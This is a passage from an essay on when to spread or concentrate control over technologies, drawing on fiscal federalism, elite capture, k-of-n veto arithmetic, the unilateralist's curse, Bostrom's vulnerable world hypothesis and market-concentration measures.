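When local governments control a public good, which everyone in an area shares, such as clean water or policing, they may neglect its benefits to people elsewhere. Wallace Oates analysed this problem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem applies when a public good benefits only the area that provides it and local governments can supply it as cheaply as the central government. Letting each area choose its own level is then at least as good as imposing one level on all of them, and better if the areas want different levels. But if some of the benefit spills over to outsiders, an area that considers only its own residents will provide too little. The choice between local and central control then depends on whether local differences matter more than the effects on outsiders.

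In a simple example, two towns, North and South, share a lake and each decide how much sewage to treat. Each extra unit is worth less to a town than the one before. When North already treats g units, one more is worth 8 − g to it after costs, so North stops at 8. For South, one more is worth 4 − g, so South stops at 4. Each unit either town treats also benefits the other by s, so the best levels for the two towns together are 8 + s for North and 4 + s for South.

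A town k units away from its best level loses k²/2, because the net benefit of the missing units falls steadily from k to zero. If left alone, each town treats s units too few, so the two together lose s². A central government that must impose a single level on both would choose the midpoint, 6 + s. This is 2 units too low for North and 2 too high for South, so the joint loss is 4 whatever the value of s.

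| Benefit to the other town, s | Best levels (North, South) | Levels the towns choose | Loss | Single central level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 5 | 8, 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 10, 6 | 8, 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 11, 7 | 8, 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Local choice is better when s is below 2, and central control is better above that. The threshold is 2 because each town's wishes are 2 away from the average. Towns that differed more would have a stronger case for deciding separately. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that a larger spillover can favour local choice if local governments would spend more than the central one.

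The most doubtful assumption is that the central government must treat both towns alike. If it could order North to treat 11 units and South 7, central control would never be worse than local control. Hayek's reply is that the central government may not know what each town wants. Another reply is that it may know and not care. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which one district's representative, picked at random, sets the level for both districts. She gives the other district nothing if no benefits spill over, because spending there doesn't help her own voters, but treats both alike if people benefit equally from spending in either district. Besley and Coate still concluded that it is better to decentralise when spillovers are small, but because they distrusted the central government rather than because it couldn't vary its policies.

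Spillovers don't always require central control. In the example, a central government could pay each town s for every unit it treats, which economists call a matching grant. With s at 3, North would choose to treat 11 units and South 7. But s is hard to estimate, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that some spillovers are so large that no grant would be enough.

In epidemics, spillovers are large and local differences matter too. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study which estimated that over two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave of COVID-19 could have been prevented if the whole country had followed the policies of the earliest and strictest states. But infection rates and the economic cost of restrictions varied from place to place, so Agrawal and colleagues favour central decisions that differ by region.

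For a technology, the equivalent question is who a user's choice could harm. A clinic that picks poor transcription software mostly harms itself and its patients, but someone who leaves a server without security updates may let criminals use it against strangers on another continent. If misuse by any one holder could be catastrophic for everybody, the spillover outweighs nearly any difference in local needs.

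### Oppression by neighbours

Giving power to small communities carries a risk that Madison described in *The Federalist 10* (1787), where he argued that oppressive majorities form more easily in such communities. He also preferred a large republic because people who share a bad motive would find it harder to act together.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in a country of ten equal towns want to expel a religious minority. They would lose a national vote. But if they all live in five of the towns, they are 60 per cent of the residents there. If each town decides for itself, they can expel the minority from half the country.

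In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker concluded that American federalism had mainly benefited Southern whites, because it left them free to oppress Black people, first under slavery and then under segregation. The national government eventually overrode the Southern states. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, for example, it could send its own officials to register Black voters.

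Riker's case is strong, but the national government did not always side with the oppressed. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a national law, required people in free states to help return those who had escaped slavery, and several Northern states passed laws to obstruct it. If slavery had been a purely national question from the start, those states might not have been able to abolish it when they did. Whether local power protects a minority depends on who controls the local and central governments, and control of either can change.

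In *Boundary Control* (2012), the political scientist Edward Gibson explains how authoritarian provinces survive inside democratic countries. Their rulers try to keep local conflicts from becoming national ones. They control the province's institutions and its dealings with national politicians, who often need the votes these rulers can deliver. Local opponents seldom win without outside allies. In the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero, Carlos Juárez dominated politics on and off for half a century, until the national government took over the province in 2004.

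Neighbours can also oppress each other without using the law. Tocqueville thought that American public opinion left writers free only within certain limits, and that those who crossed them were shunned rather than imprisoned. Chalmers concludes from this that a community can be decentralised and still unfree.

The freedom to leave is an unreliable protection on its own, though it is the usual defence of local power. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that residents choose between towns much as customers choose between shops. Agrawal and colleagues find mixed evidence for this. Americans moved into areas where industrial pollution had fallen. But if people were sorting themselves by what they wanted from government, towns should have grown more different over time, and one long-run study found that they had grown more alike. Moving also costs more in poor countries. Local power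 is much safer where an outside body can enforce a few basic rights. For example, a social network made up of a thousand small servers, each run by one volunteer, has no central owner, but a member whom the volunteer bans may have nobody to appeal to.

### Hidden hierarchy

A group can also distribute power equally in principle while a few people hold most of it in practice. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, described this in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected leaders and formal rules. She argued that no group can be without structure. Members who are friends talk between meetings and often agree on a decision before anyone else has heard about it. If the group has no official way to share information, it spreads only through these friendships, and members outside them have little influence.

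Nobody appointed these informal leaders, so nobody could dismiss them. Joining them depended more on background, personality and free time than on ability. In the movement's early days it usually helped to be married, and women with full-time jobs could rarely attend enough meetings. Because the movement refused to choose spokeswomen, journalists chose them, and the movement couldn't remove them either. It also struggled to act on a national scale. Unstructured groups ended up supporting campaigns designed by structured organisations such as the National Organization for Women. Freeman conceded that spreading power so thinly stopped any one person from dominating completely, but thought it made the movement as ineffective as possible.

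Cathy Levine objected in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (*Black Rose*, 1974) that Freeman had misrepresented leaderless groups. Levine saw small groups based on trust as a deliberate way to resist elitism, rather than a failure to organise. The two disagreed less than their titles suggest. Freeman accepted that an unstructured group can work well if it is small and has one narrow task, if its members are alike and in constant contact, and if several of them can do each job. She doubted that a national movement could work this way.

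Her remedy was for groups to delegate particular tasks to named people, hold them responsible, rotate the posts, and spread authority as widely as was reasonable. Her objection is therefore to power that nobody acknowledges. So a simple test for projects that claim to have no leaders is to find out "with whom it is important to check before a decision is made". In an open-source project, for example, anyone may be able to propose a change, while three maintainers decide which changes to accept.

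### Capture by local elites

A local elite can take over a decision-making body despite its formal rules. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, compared this danger with corruption in central government. In their models, central officials who deliver local services can steal because their superiors cannot watch them closely. Giving the job to local governments reduces the theft. But local elections are often less competitive than national ones, and local interest groups organise more easily, so powerful residents can steer the benefits towards themselves. A programme for the poor might then waste less money but do less for the neediest places.

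Spreading power has had mixed results. In Pakistan, handing irrigation management to local farmers' organisations led to more water theft and a distribution that favoured large landowners. In Uganda, school districts received only 13 per cent of the grants meant for them, because local officials and politicians took most of the rest. But in Malawi, subsidies reached the right people more efficiently when local chiefs distributed them than under a centralised system, probably because the chiefs knew who needed help.

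Chalmers's doubts about community control of AI are partly about capture by an organised or articulate minority. He asks who counts as the community and who attends its meetings, and points out that neither Bookchin nor present-day activists have designed a safeguard against such a minority. He also asks how to weigh effects on different communities. A hospital's scheduling software affects patients, nurses and taxpayers differently, so whoever decides which of them counts as "the community" may also be deciding the outcome.

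Pay and random selection can partly solve the problem of who turns up. The Distributed AI Research Institute paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own working conditions, so people who could not work for free could still take part. Selecting members by lot, as courts do with juries, would make it harder for activists to take most of the seats. But the data workers supplied evidence and did not make the final decisions, and people have a much stronger reason to capture a local body once it controls something valuable.

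### What happened when governments decentralised

Fisman and Gatti, in *Decentralization and Corruption* (working paper 2000, journal version 2002), found that countries whose local governments do more of the public spending tend to have less corruption. This may be because honest governments are more willing to decentralise. To address this, Fisman and Gatti predicted how decentralised each country would be from the origin of its legal system, such as English common law or continental civil law, which present-day corruption cannot have affected. The relationship became even stronger. But this method isolates the effect of decentralisation only if legal origins influence corruption in no other way, and they might well do so through the courts.

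Fan and colleagues (2009), as reported by Agrawal and colleagues, asked firms in 80 countries about their experience of corruption and found that bribery was more common where government had more layers and more separate units. The two findings can both be true, because a country can let its towns spend a lot without having many layers of government. The studies also measured corruption differently, one by reputation and the other by what firms had encountered. The claim that "decentralisation reduces corruption" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies which power has moved and to whom.

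Treisman examined the arguments for and against decentralisation in *The Architecture of Government* (2007). He found that many of the arguments for letting communities choose their own rulers and policies could hold in particular cases, but none seemed likely to hold in general. He could not identify observable conditions under which the good effects would outweigh the bad. Later reviews are hardly more encouraging. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research has dampened the optimism of the 1990s and early 2000s, and that some countries have moved power back to the centre. In *Decentralization in Theory and Practice*, Shrestha and Hankla (2025) find that the effects on growth, poverty, inequality, corruption and crisis response vary widely with a country's institutions and the design of the reform, and that no single model suits every country.

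Failing to find a general effect doesn't prove there is none. *Federalism as Compared to What?* explains why cross-country studies struggle to find one. There are few countries, certain institutions tend to occur together, and researchers often have more factors to consider than countries.

These studies help us judge technology mainly because they identify mechanisms, such as capture and spillovers, that could also affect technologies. We can't use them to predict how large the effects would be, or even whether spreading control would help on balance. A regional government has a fixed territory and voters, while a technology's users may live anywhere and have no vote. A national government can often change a regional government's powers if the reform goes badly, but once control of a technology has been spread, it may be impossible to reverse.

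The evidence also poses a limited problem for the presumption in favour of decentralisation. It does not support the belief that spreading power usually improves things. But the presumption rests mainly on the danger of rare disasters, and studies of average results are of little use in judging that danger.

### Accountability as the rival value

If the results of decentralisation depend so heavily on local institutions, perhaps the real value is accountability, and the number of power holders is only a rough measure of it. A power holder is accountable when people outside the holder's control can find out what the holder did, and can then punish, overrule or replace them. Chalmers holds a version of this view, writing that freedom has depended on power being "answerable to more than one authority at a time", never on its being small.

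We can test the claim by comparing cases with the same number of power holders but different degrees of accountability. Agrawal and colleagues describe research finding that the same Brazilian local governments did more for residents with extra local tax revenue than with extra grant money. In Switzerland, large windfalls from other governments led municipalities to raise spending for years, mainly to the benefit of public employees. Unexpected growth in their own tax bases had no such effect. A likely explanation is that residents watch their own taxes more closely than money from elsewhere, although grants may differ from taxes in other ways.

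For preventing abuse, whether power holders can be held accountable matters more than how many of them there are. A water company may be the only supplier in its region, but a regulator can inspect its accounts, cap its prices and take away its licence. Personal information may be in the hands of hundreds of data brokers, companies that buy and sell it, and none of them is very powerful. But if one leaks a woman's address to a man who is stalking her, she will probably never learn which one was responsible.

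Who a power holder answers to matters. Juárez needed allies in national politics, and a company's managers answer to its shareholders, but this does little to protect the people under their power. Chalmers's formula is incomplete because a power holder could answer to several authorities that all profit from abuse of that power.

Having many independent decision-makers helps limit the damage from errors and make use of local knowledge, even when those in power are already accountable. A company that is fully accountable to courts, regulators and customers can still release a faulty update that disables the computers in every hospital at once, and fining it afterwards won't repair them. Similarly, an official who can be dismissed for bad decisions may still be too far away to know which roads flood in spring.

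Having several suppliers is also a safeguard in case accountability fails. A regulator's staff may hope to work for the company they regulate, or a government may depend on the company too heavily to dare punish it. The regulator can still look as strict on paper as it did before. Even then, customers can turn to a second supplier without the regulator's help, and this safeguard is most valuable against entrenchment.

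A proposal can increase accountability while reducing the number of power holders. For example, a government might replace three unregulated suppliers with one that it supervises closely. That could be a good choice if the main danger is suppliers cheating their customers, but it is a bad one if the danger is a single mistake that affects everybody, or a supplier that could eventually control its supervisor.

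## Count who can act alone and who can block

Spreading power can mean letting more people act or letting more people stop an action, and these have opposite effects on risk. If any of ten laboratories can release an altered virus, the public depends on all ten to behave well, but if a release needs the consent of all ten, one sensible laboratory can prevent it. People call both arrangements decentralised, so the third step in judging a technology is to count how many holders can act alone and how many it takes to block an action.

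The count should be based on what people can do, regardless of what the rules permit. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, cited in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), American officers several ranks below the president had authority to launch nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. Still more officers, he reports, could physically have launched them without that authority.

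### The arithmetic of k-of-n control

Under k-of-n control, an action needs the agreement of at least k of n holders. Any holder can act alone if k is 1, and every holder has a veto if k equals n. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusals, so five holders can block one under a six-of-ten rule.

Suppose that each holder would agree to an action with probability p, independently of the others. To find the chance that the action goes ahead, work out the chance that exactly k holders agree, then exactly k + 1, and so on up to n, and add them together:

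P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. When any holder can act alone, the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one holder agrees.

If each holder of a technology has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in any year, a single controller poses a 1 per cent risk. With ten holders who can each act alone, the risk is 9.6 per cent, and with a hundred it is 63 per cent. If six of ten holders must agree to the misuse, the risk falls to about one in five billion. Even if only two of the ten must agree, it is 0.43 per cent, less than half the single controller's risk.

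Vetoes also stop good actions. If each of ten holders independently approves a good action 90 per cent of the time, requiring all ten to approve lets through only 35 per cent of good actions, while requiring at least six lets through 99.8 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that a good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | Almost 100% |
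| Two of ten | 0.43% | Almost 100% |
| Six of ten | About 1 in 5 billion | 99.8% |
| All ten | Practically zero | 35% |

On these figures, a six-of-ten rule allows more good actions and fewer bad ones than a single controller. Requiring all ten to agree removes a risk that was already negligible and blocks nearly two-thirds of the good actions. The table leaves out delay, though, and finding six people at three in the morning may take too long. When the action is stopping a machine, the best rule is often to let anyone do it alone. A factory lets any worker on the line press the emergency button, because a needless stop does much less harm than a crushed hand.

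### When the holders are not independent

In practice, holders are rarely fully independent. They may work for the same employer, panic at the same news, or run the same software, which can let one hacker impersonate them all.

Suppose that a tenth of each holder's 1 per cent risk comes from a shared cause that would make all ten misuse their power at once. The yearly risk under the six-of-ten rule is then about one in a thousand, roughly five million times the earlier figure. Requiring all ten to agree would hardly reduce it, because the shared cause affects all ten. Where anybody can act alone, the same correlation lowers the risk slightly, to 8.7 per cent, because more of the misuses happen together. If the holders always acted together, every rule would have the same 1 per cent risk as a single controller.

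Bostrom notes that during the failed Moscow coup of 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, so what looked like three separate holders was in practice one group. A risk estimate of one in five billion therefore mostly reflects the assumption that holders act independently. An evaluator learns more by listing whatever could make k holders act together, such as a common owner, a common supplier or a government that can give them all orders.

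### How bad a misuse would be, and how often defenders would stop it

The formula treats all misuses as equally harmful, but a single controller may be able to do far more damage than any of ten separate holders. If one separate holder's misuse causes a loss of 1 and the controller's causes a loss of S, the controller's expected loss is 0.01S a year. Ten separate holders have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one misuse a year, so their expected loss is lower than the controller's only if S is more than about 9.6. If the damage from several misuses in the same year adds up, the threshold is exactly 10.

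If damage is proportional to power, splitting a power into ten equal pieces therefore gains nothing on average, because each misuse does a tenth of the damage but misuse happens ten times as often. Splitting helps on average only if damage grows faster than power. That is probably true of police forces, since only a national force could cancel an election, but it is false of an engineered virus, which would kill as many people if it escaped from a small laboratory as from a large one. For the virus, S is 1, and ten holders are almost ten times as dangerous as one.

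If defenders stop 90 per cent of misuses, each holder's effective risk falls to 0.1 per cent, and ten holders together carry a risk of about 1 per cent, the same as one controller whom nobody can stop. But this comparison is fair only if the same defences would fail against the single controller. That is plausible when the controller also commands the police or runs the network, and much less so for an ordinary company. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent as the number of holders grows, defenders must stop about 99 per cent of misuses by a hundred holders, and 99.9999 per cent by a million.

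### Well-meaning people who act alone

Nobody in these calculations has to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All twenty want what is best for humanity. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one decides the benefits are greater and releases the particles. Under this "unilateralist's curse", the most optimistic country in effect decides for everybody, and adding countries makes it more likely that at least one is far too optimistic.

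In the paper's model, each agent estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. A majority vote among the same five would approve the action only about 3 per cent of the time.

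Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Giving every member of a group a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Some of their vetoes only protect national interests. But when the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks. That is a claim about the common good, which other members could have judged differently.

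Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, though this takes time and the evidence is sometimes itself dangerous. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, an agent should act only if that estimate is above 0.54 when one other person could also act, and above 1 when three others could. Or they can accept a group decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

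Any vote requires deciding who should take part. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought the project a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. Millions of people who would bear the consequences might also have no vote.

An obvious objection is Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a majority vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest. They add that a wider vote that included members of the public might have favoured the leak.

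The objection is especially strong for anyone worried about concentrated power, because insiders who defy a secretive organisation are one of the few checks on it. The best answer is to let k depend on which mistake would be worse. If a whistleblower wrongly accuses a ministry, the ministry can publish a rebuttal, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. The same policy can consistently let any one person expose misconduct and require several to approve the release of a dangerous organism. Some disclosures could both check power and cause irreversible harm. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism already, and each had kept it secret.

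### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might let almost anybody cause a catastrophe. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

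Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Suppose physics had been different, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if certain to be caught, which is more than 8,000 people out of eight billion. A six-of-ten rule would be useless because nobody would need permission, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter these people. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one attacker might be enough.

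Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most serious crimes, no authority can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

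Some black balls don't put power in many hands. If a nuclear power could destroy its rival's whole arsenal by striking first, two frightened governments might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Other black balls are technologies that tempt billions of people into slightly harmful acts, as fossil fuels do, or experiments that go catastrophically wrong even though everybody was careful. Reducing the number of holders is a direct remedy only for something like easy nukes.

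For that case Bostrom considers a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or the police. This would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also considers global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part, since a plotter needs only one country without surveillance.

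Bostrom does not say that the world should build either. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he does not settle whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. The dangers include extreme forms of domination and entrenchment. Surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone show that another way is better.

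One safeguard he suggests is k-of-n control over surveillance, where the system works only when several independent parties give permission. This is very safe on paper, but it depends on the parties staying independent. They would be least independent just after a massacre, when the same event would have frightened all of them and people would most want to switch the system on.

Waiting until a black ball appears may not work either. A surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom admits that building the system early and leaving it switched off would create "turnkey totalitarianism" for whoever later gained control of it.

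Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cases like easy nukes, and warned of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. The evidence cannot settle the matter, because nobody has yet drawn a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it), and a thought experiment does not show that one exists. But the hypothesis does show that the presumption for decentralisation is weakest where one person could cause enormous harm without help and nobody could stop them in time.

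### Security that costs liberty

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) against the idea that safety requires a government, a careful laboratory or a benevolent AI to take charge. He accepts that the risks are real, but objects that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when it built the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He argues that trying to be perfectly safe from every risk, real or imagined, is "doomed to fail" and will also take away people's liberty. He wants safeguards, but also evidence about how large each risk is and whether the safeguards work. He also doubts that a period of central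 control would lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions so often end in authoritarian rule.

Barak's examples show that officials exaggerate threats and keep the powers they gain. They are weaker evidence about Bostrom's worst case, because neither Soviet spies nor terrorists could have killed a billion people in an afternoon. If a weapon could do that, a large loss of liberty might be worth accepting, though Barak could fairly ask how anyone would know it was coming. His demand for evidence is hardest to meet for the worst dangers, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

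### Buterin's alternative: defence for everyone

Buterin proposes leaving power with many holders and raising the share of misuses that defenders stop. He calls this programme "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. In the 2023 essay that introduced it, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he objects to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope that they use it wisely.

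In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with Wiblin, Buterin imagines that somebody releases a plague that kills 45 per cent of those infected, each of whom infects 18 others. Today it would reach every major city before anybody worked out how to respond. With better defences, people would detect it early in sewage and in social media posts about feeling ill, using open tools that hobbyists and foreign governments could also run, so no single government could hide the outbreak. Filtered indoor air would slow the spread, and quickly developed vaccines would follow. Buterin thinks many such measures need no authoritarianism and at most about $5 billion of public money, yet governments lost interest once they stopped thinking about COVID-19.

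He also argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to develop freer governments than places open to invasion, such as the Mongolian steppe. He picked these examples to illustrate the claim, so they don't test it. He is also wary of military technology, because today's defender may use the same weapons for something else a year from now.

Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, but they disagree about a world authority that could halt dangerous research. Buterin expects that people would fight to control such an authority and use it for other purposes, such as banning genetic engineering. In nine polls covering different candidates for the monopoly, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed for ten years or monopolised by one organisation with a ten-year lead.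 Most chose delay in every poll. Nielsen points out that followers of Buterin, who created Ethereum, are unusually likely to distrust central control.

### Critics who think defence may come too late

Nielsen, a scientist who admires much of d/acc, thinks it has no answer to "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. If there are any, he thinks the only sensible protection is never to discover them. He notes that people have dealt with earlier threats, such as the hole in the ozone layer, by responding more strongly as the danger grew. That works only if the early damage is survivable, and a recipe for ruin might not allow a second attempt. Bostrom similarly argues that speeding up protective technology can gain time but cannot solve the problem if destruction will always be easier than defence.

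Nielsen also objects that markets supply too little defence. The makers of the COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, so a company has little reason to prepare for the next pandemic. He finds no explanation in Buterin's essay of how markets should change. He also doubts that anyone can easily sort technologies into offensive and defensive, since many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. These objections don't undermine most of the programme. Clean indoor air would be worth having even in a world with recipes for ruin, but it would be a reason to spread biological tools widely only if it stopped nearly all the attacks those tools made possible.

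### Whether defence improves as everyone gets stronger

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when a technology strengthens attackers and defenders equally, it often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

In one model of the search for software flaws, an attacker and a defender each find flaws at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker has A(N − D)/N usable flaws on average. For a program with ten flaws, that average is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten.

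Invasions follow the same pattern. An army with few troops leaves gaps in its line, and an attacker can concentrate its forces on one of them. As both armies grow, the defender eventually fills the gaps. France's border fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost of extending them, and in 1940 Germany went around them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have fared better if both sides had spent twice as much.

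This pattern supports Buterin's hopes only where weak points are limited in number and defenders can cover almost all of them. The paper suggests that this may be true of defence against drone swarms but probably not of missile defence. In its software model, finding a flaw is also enough to fix it, whereas a hospital that installs updates six months late stays exposed to publicly known flaws. Whether freely downloadable AI models help attackers or defenders more depends partly on how close software is to the point where more searching for flaws favours defence. There may be far too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one, which is a reason to favour measures such as air filters that don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming.

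Moving from a world that favours attack to one that favours defence could also be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely, but also shorter and cheaper. So if attack starts with a very large advantage, a modest improvement in defence could leave both states worse off until defence improves further.

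## Find where control sits and measure how concentrated it is

The fourth step in judging a technology is to find out who holds each power over it, and then to measure how concentrated that power is. In email, for example, anyone can set up a server, the servers exchange messages under shared rules, and no company owns the system. But if a large provider's spam filter rejects messages from a small server, the small server's owner can do very little about it. The power to run a server is therefore much less concentrated than the power to decide whose messages arrive.

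In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023), Nottingham calls an internet function centralised when one organisation or a small group has the exclusive ability to observe, capture or control it, or to extract rent from it. The document belongs to the series in which internet engineers publish their standards, but it gives his own views and sets no standard. He warns that attempts to decentralise a system often just move the centralisation somewhere else. Many independent computers run the Ethereum blockchain, for example, but its 2022 "merge", which cut its energy use, needed a coordinated effort that he describes as centralised, though benign in most eyes. He therefore repeats the media scholar Nathan Schneider's request that people who propose decentralisation be "really, really clear" about which features of a system they mean to decentralise.

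### Who holds which power at which layer

An evaluator can meet Schneider's request with a table. The columns are the five parts of control: deciding how people use the technology, changing it, pricing it, observing its users, and cutting off their access. The rows are the system's layers, the parts that must all work for the system to work. Each cell names whoever can exercise that power at that layer without anyone else's consent.

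The powers need separate columns because someone can hold one without the others. Companies that carry web traffic could once read, alter and block pages. Encryption removed most of their ability to read and alter pages, but they can still block a connection.

The right layers depend on the technology. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) divides a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware to geography, and lists the parties that control each one. The list includes cloud providers, because many people who help run a blockchain do so on rented machines. For AI, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy.

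Suppose a hospital uses software that writes up doctors' notes. A small company sells the software, which runs an open-weight model on computers rented from a cloud provider. Part of the table might look like this:

| Layer | Decide use | Change | Price | Observe | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud provider | Chip designer | Chip designer | Usually nobody | Chip designer, for new chips only |
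| Cloud computers | Software company, within the provider's terms | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, to some extent | Cloud provider |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with a copy, within the licence | Anyone with a copy, within the licence | Nobody, if copies are free | Nobody | Nobody, for existing copies |
| Note-writing software | Hospital, within the company's terms | Software company | Software company | Software company | Software company |

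The last column shows that either the software company or the cloud provider could stop the hospital's notes tomorrow, so judging the system by its model alone would overstate how decentralised it is. The open model helps the hospital only if the hospital can get it running somewhere else in time.

Ovezik and colleagues turn such a table into a pass-or-fail test. A blockchain fails if a single person or organisation controls enough of any layer to break a property its users rely on, such as its ability to keep recording payments. The hospital's system would fail twice. Its water supply would probably fail too, but few people would want several competing sets of pipes. Failing the test is a reason to ask what harm the controller could do, which may be small or well regulated.

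### Machines, owners and shared records

*When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) summarises three meanings of "decentralised" that Buterin distinguished in 2017. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many computers make up a system, and political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns whether the system's data and interface behave as a single object. To test for this, Buterin imagines cutting the system in half, users included, and asks whether both halves could carry on independently. The English language would pass this test, but a blockchain would fail because its halves would soon hold conflicting records of who owns what.

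a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, written by an investor in blockchain companies, argues that only the political sense of "decentralised" is useful, since engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architecture. This is a reasonable rule about vocabulary, and it prevents a company from calling itself decentralised just because it runs a million computers. But the other two senses still help an evaluator. Architecture matters if the feared harm is a single failure that stops everything. A single shared record also shows where political control is likely to settle, because somebody has to manage it. For example, many local servers look up the internet's domain names, but they all rely on one master list, so engineers and governments have argued for years about who should oversee it.

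### Three measures of concentration

Once the table is complete, an evaluator can measure how concentrated one power is at one layer. Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, run a payment network. They hold 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes, and changing the network's rules takes 51 per cent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

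The index is close to zero when there are many tiny holders and 10,000 when there is only one. For the payment network, it is 2,500 + 2,401 + 1 = 4,902. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same value, which here is just over two.

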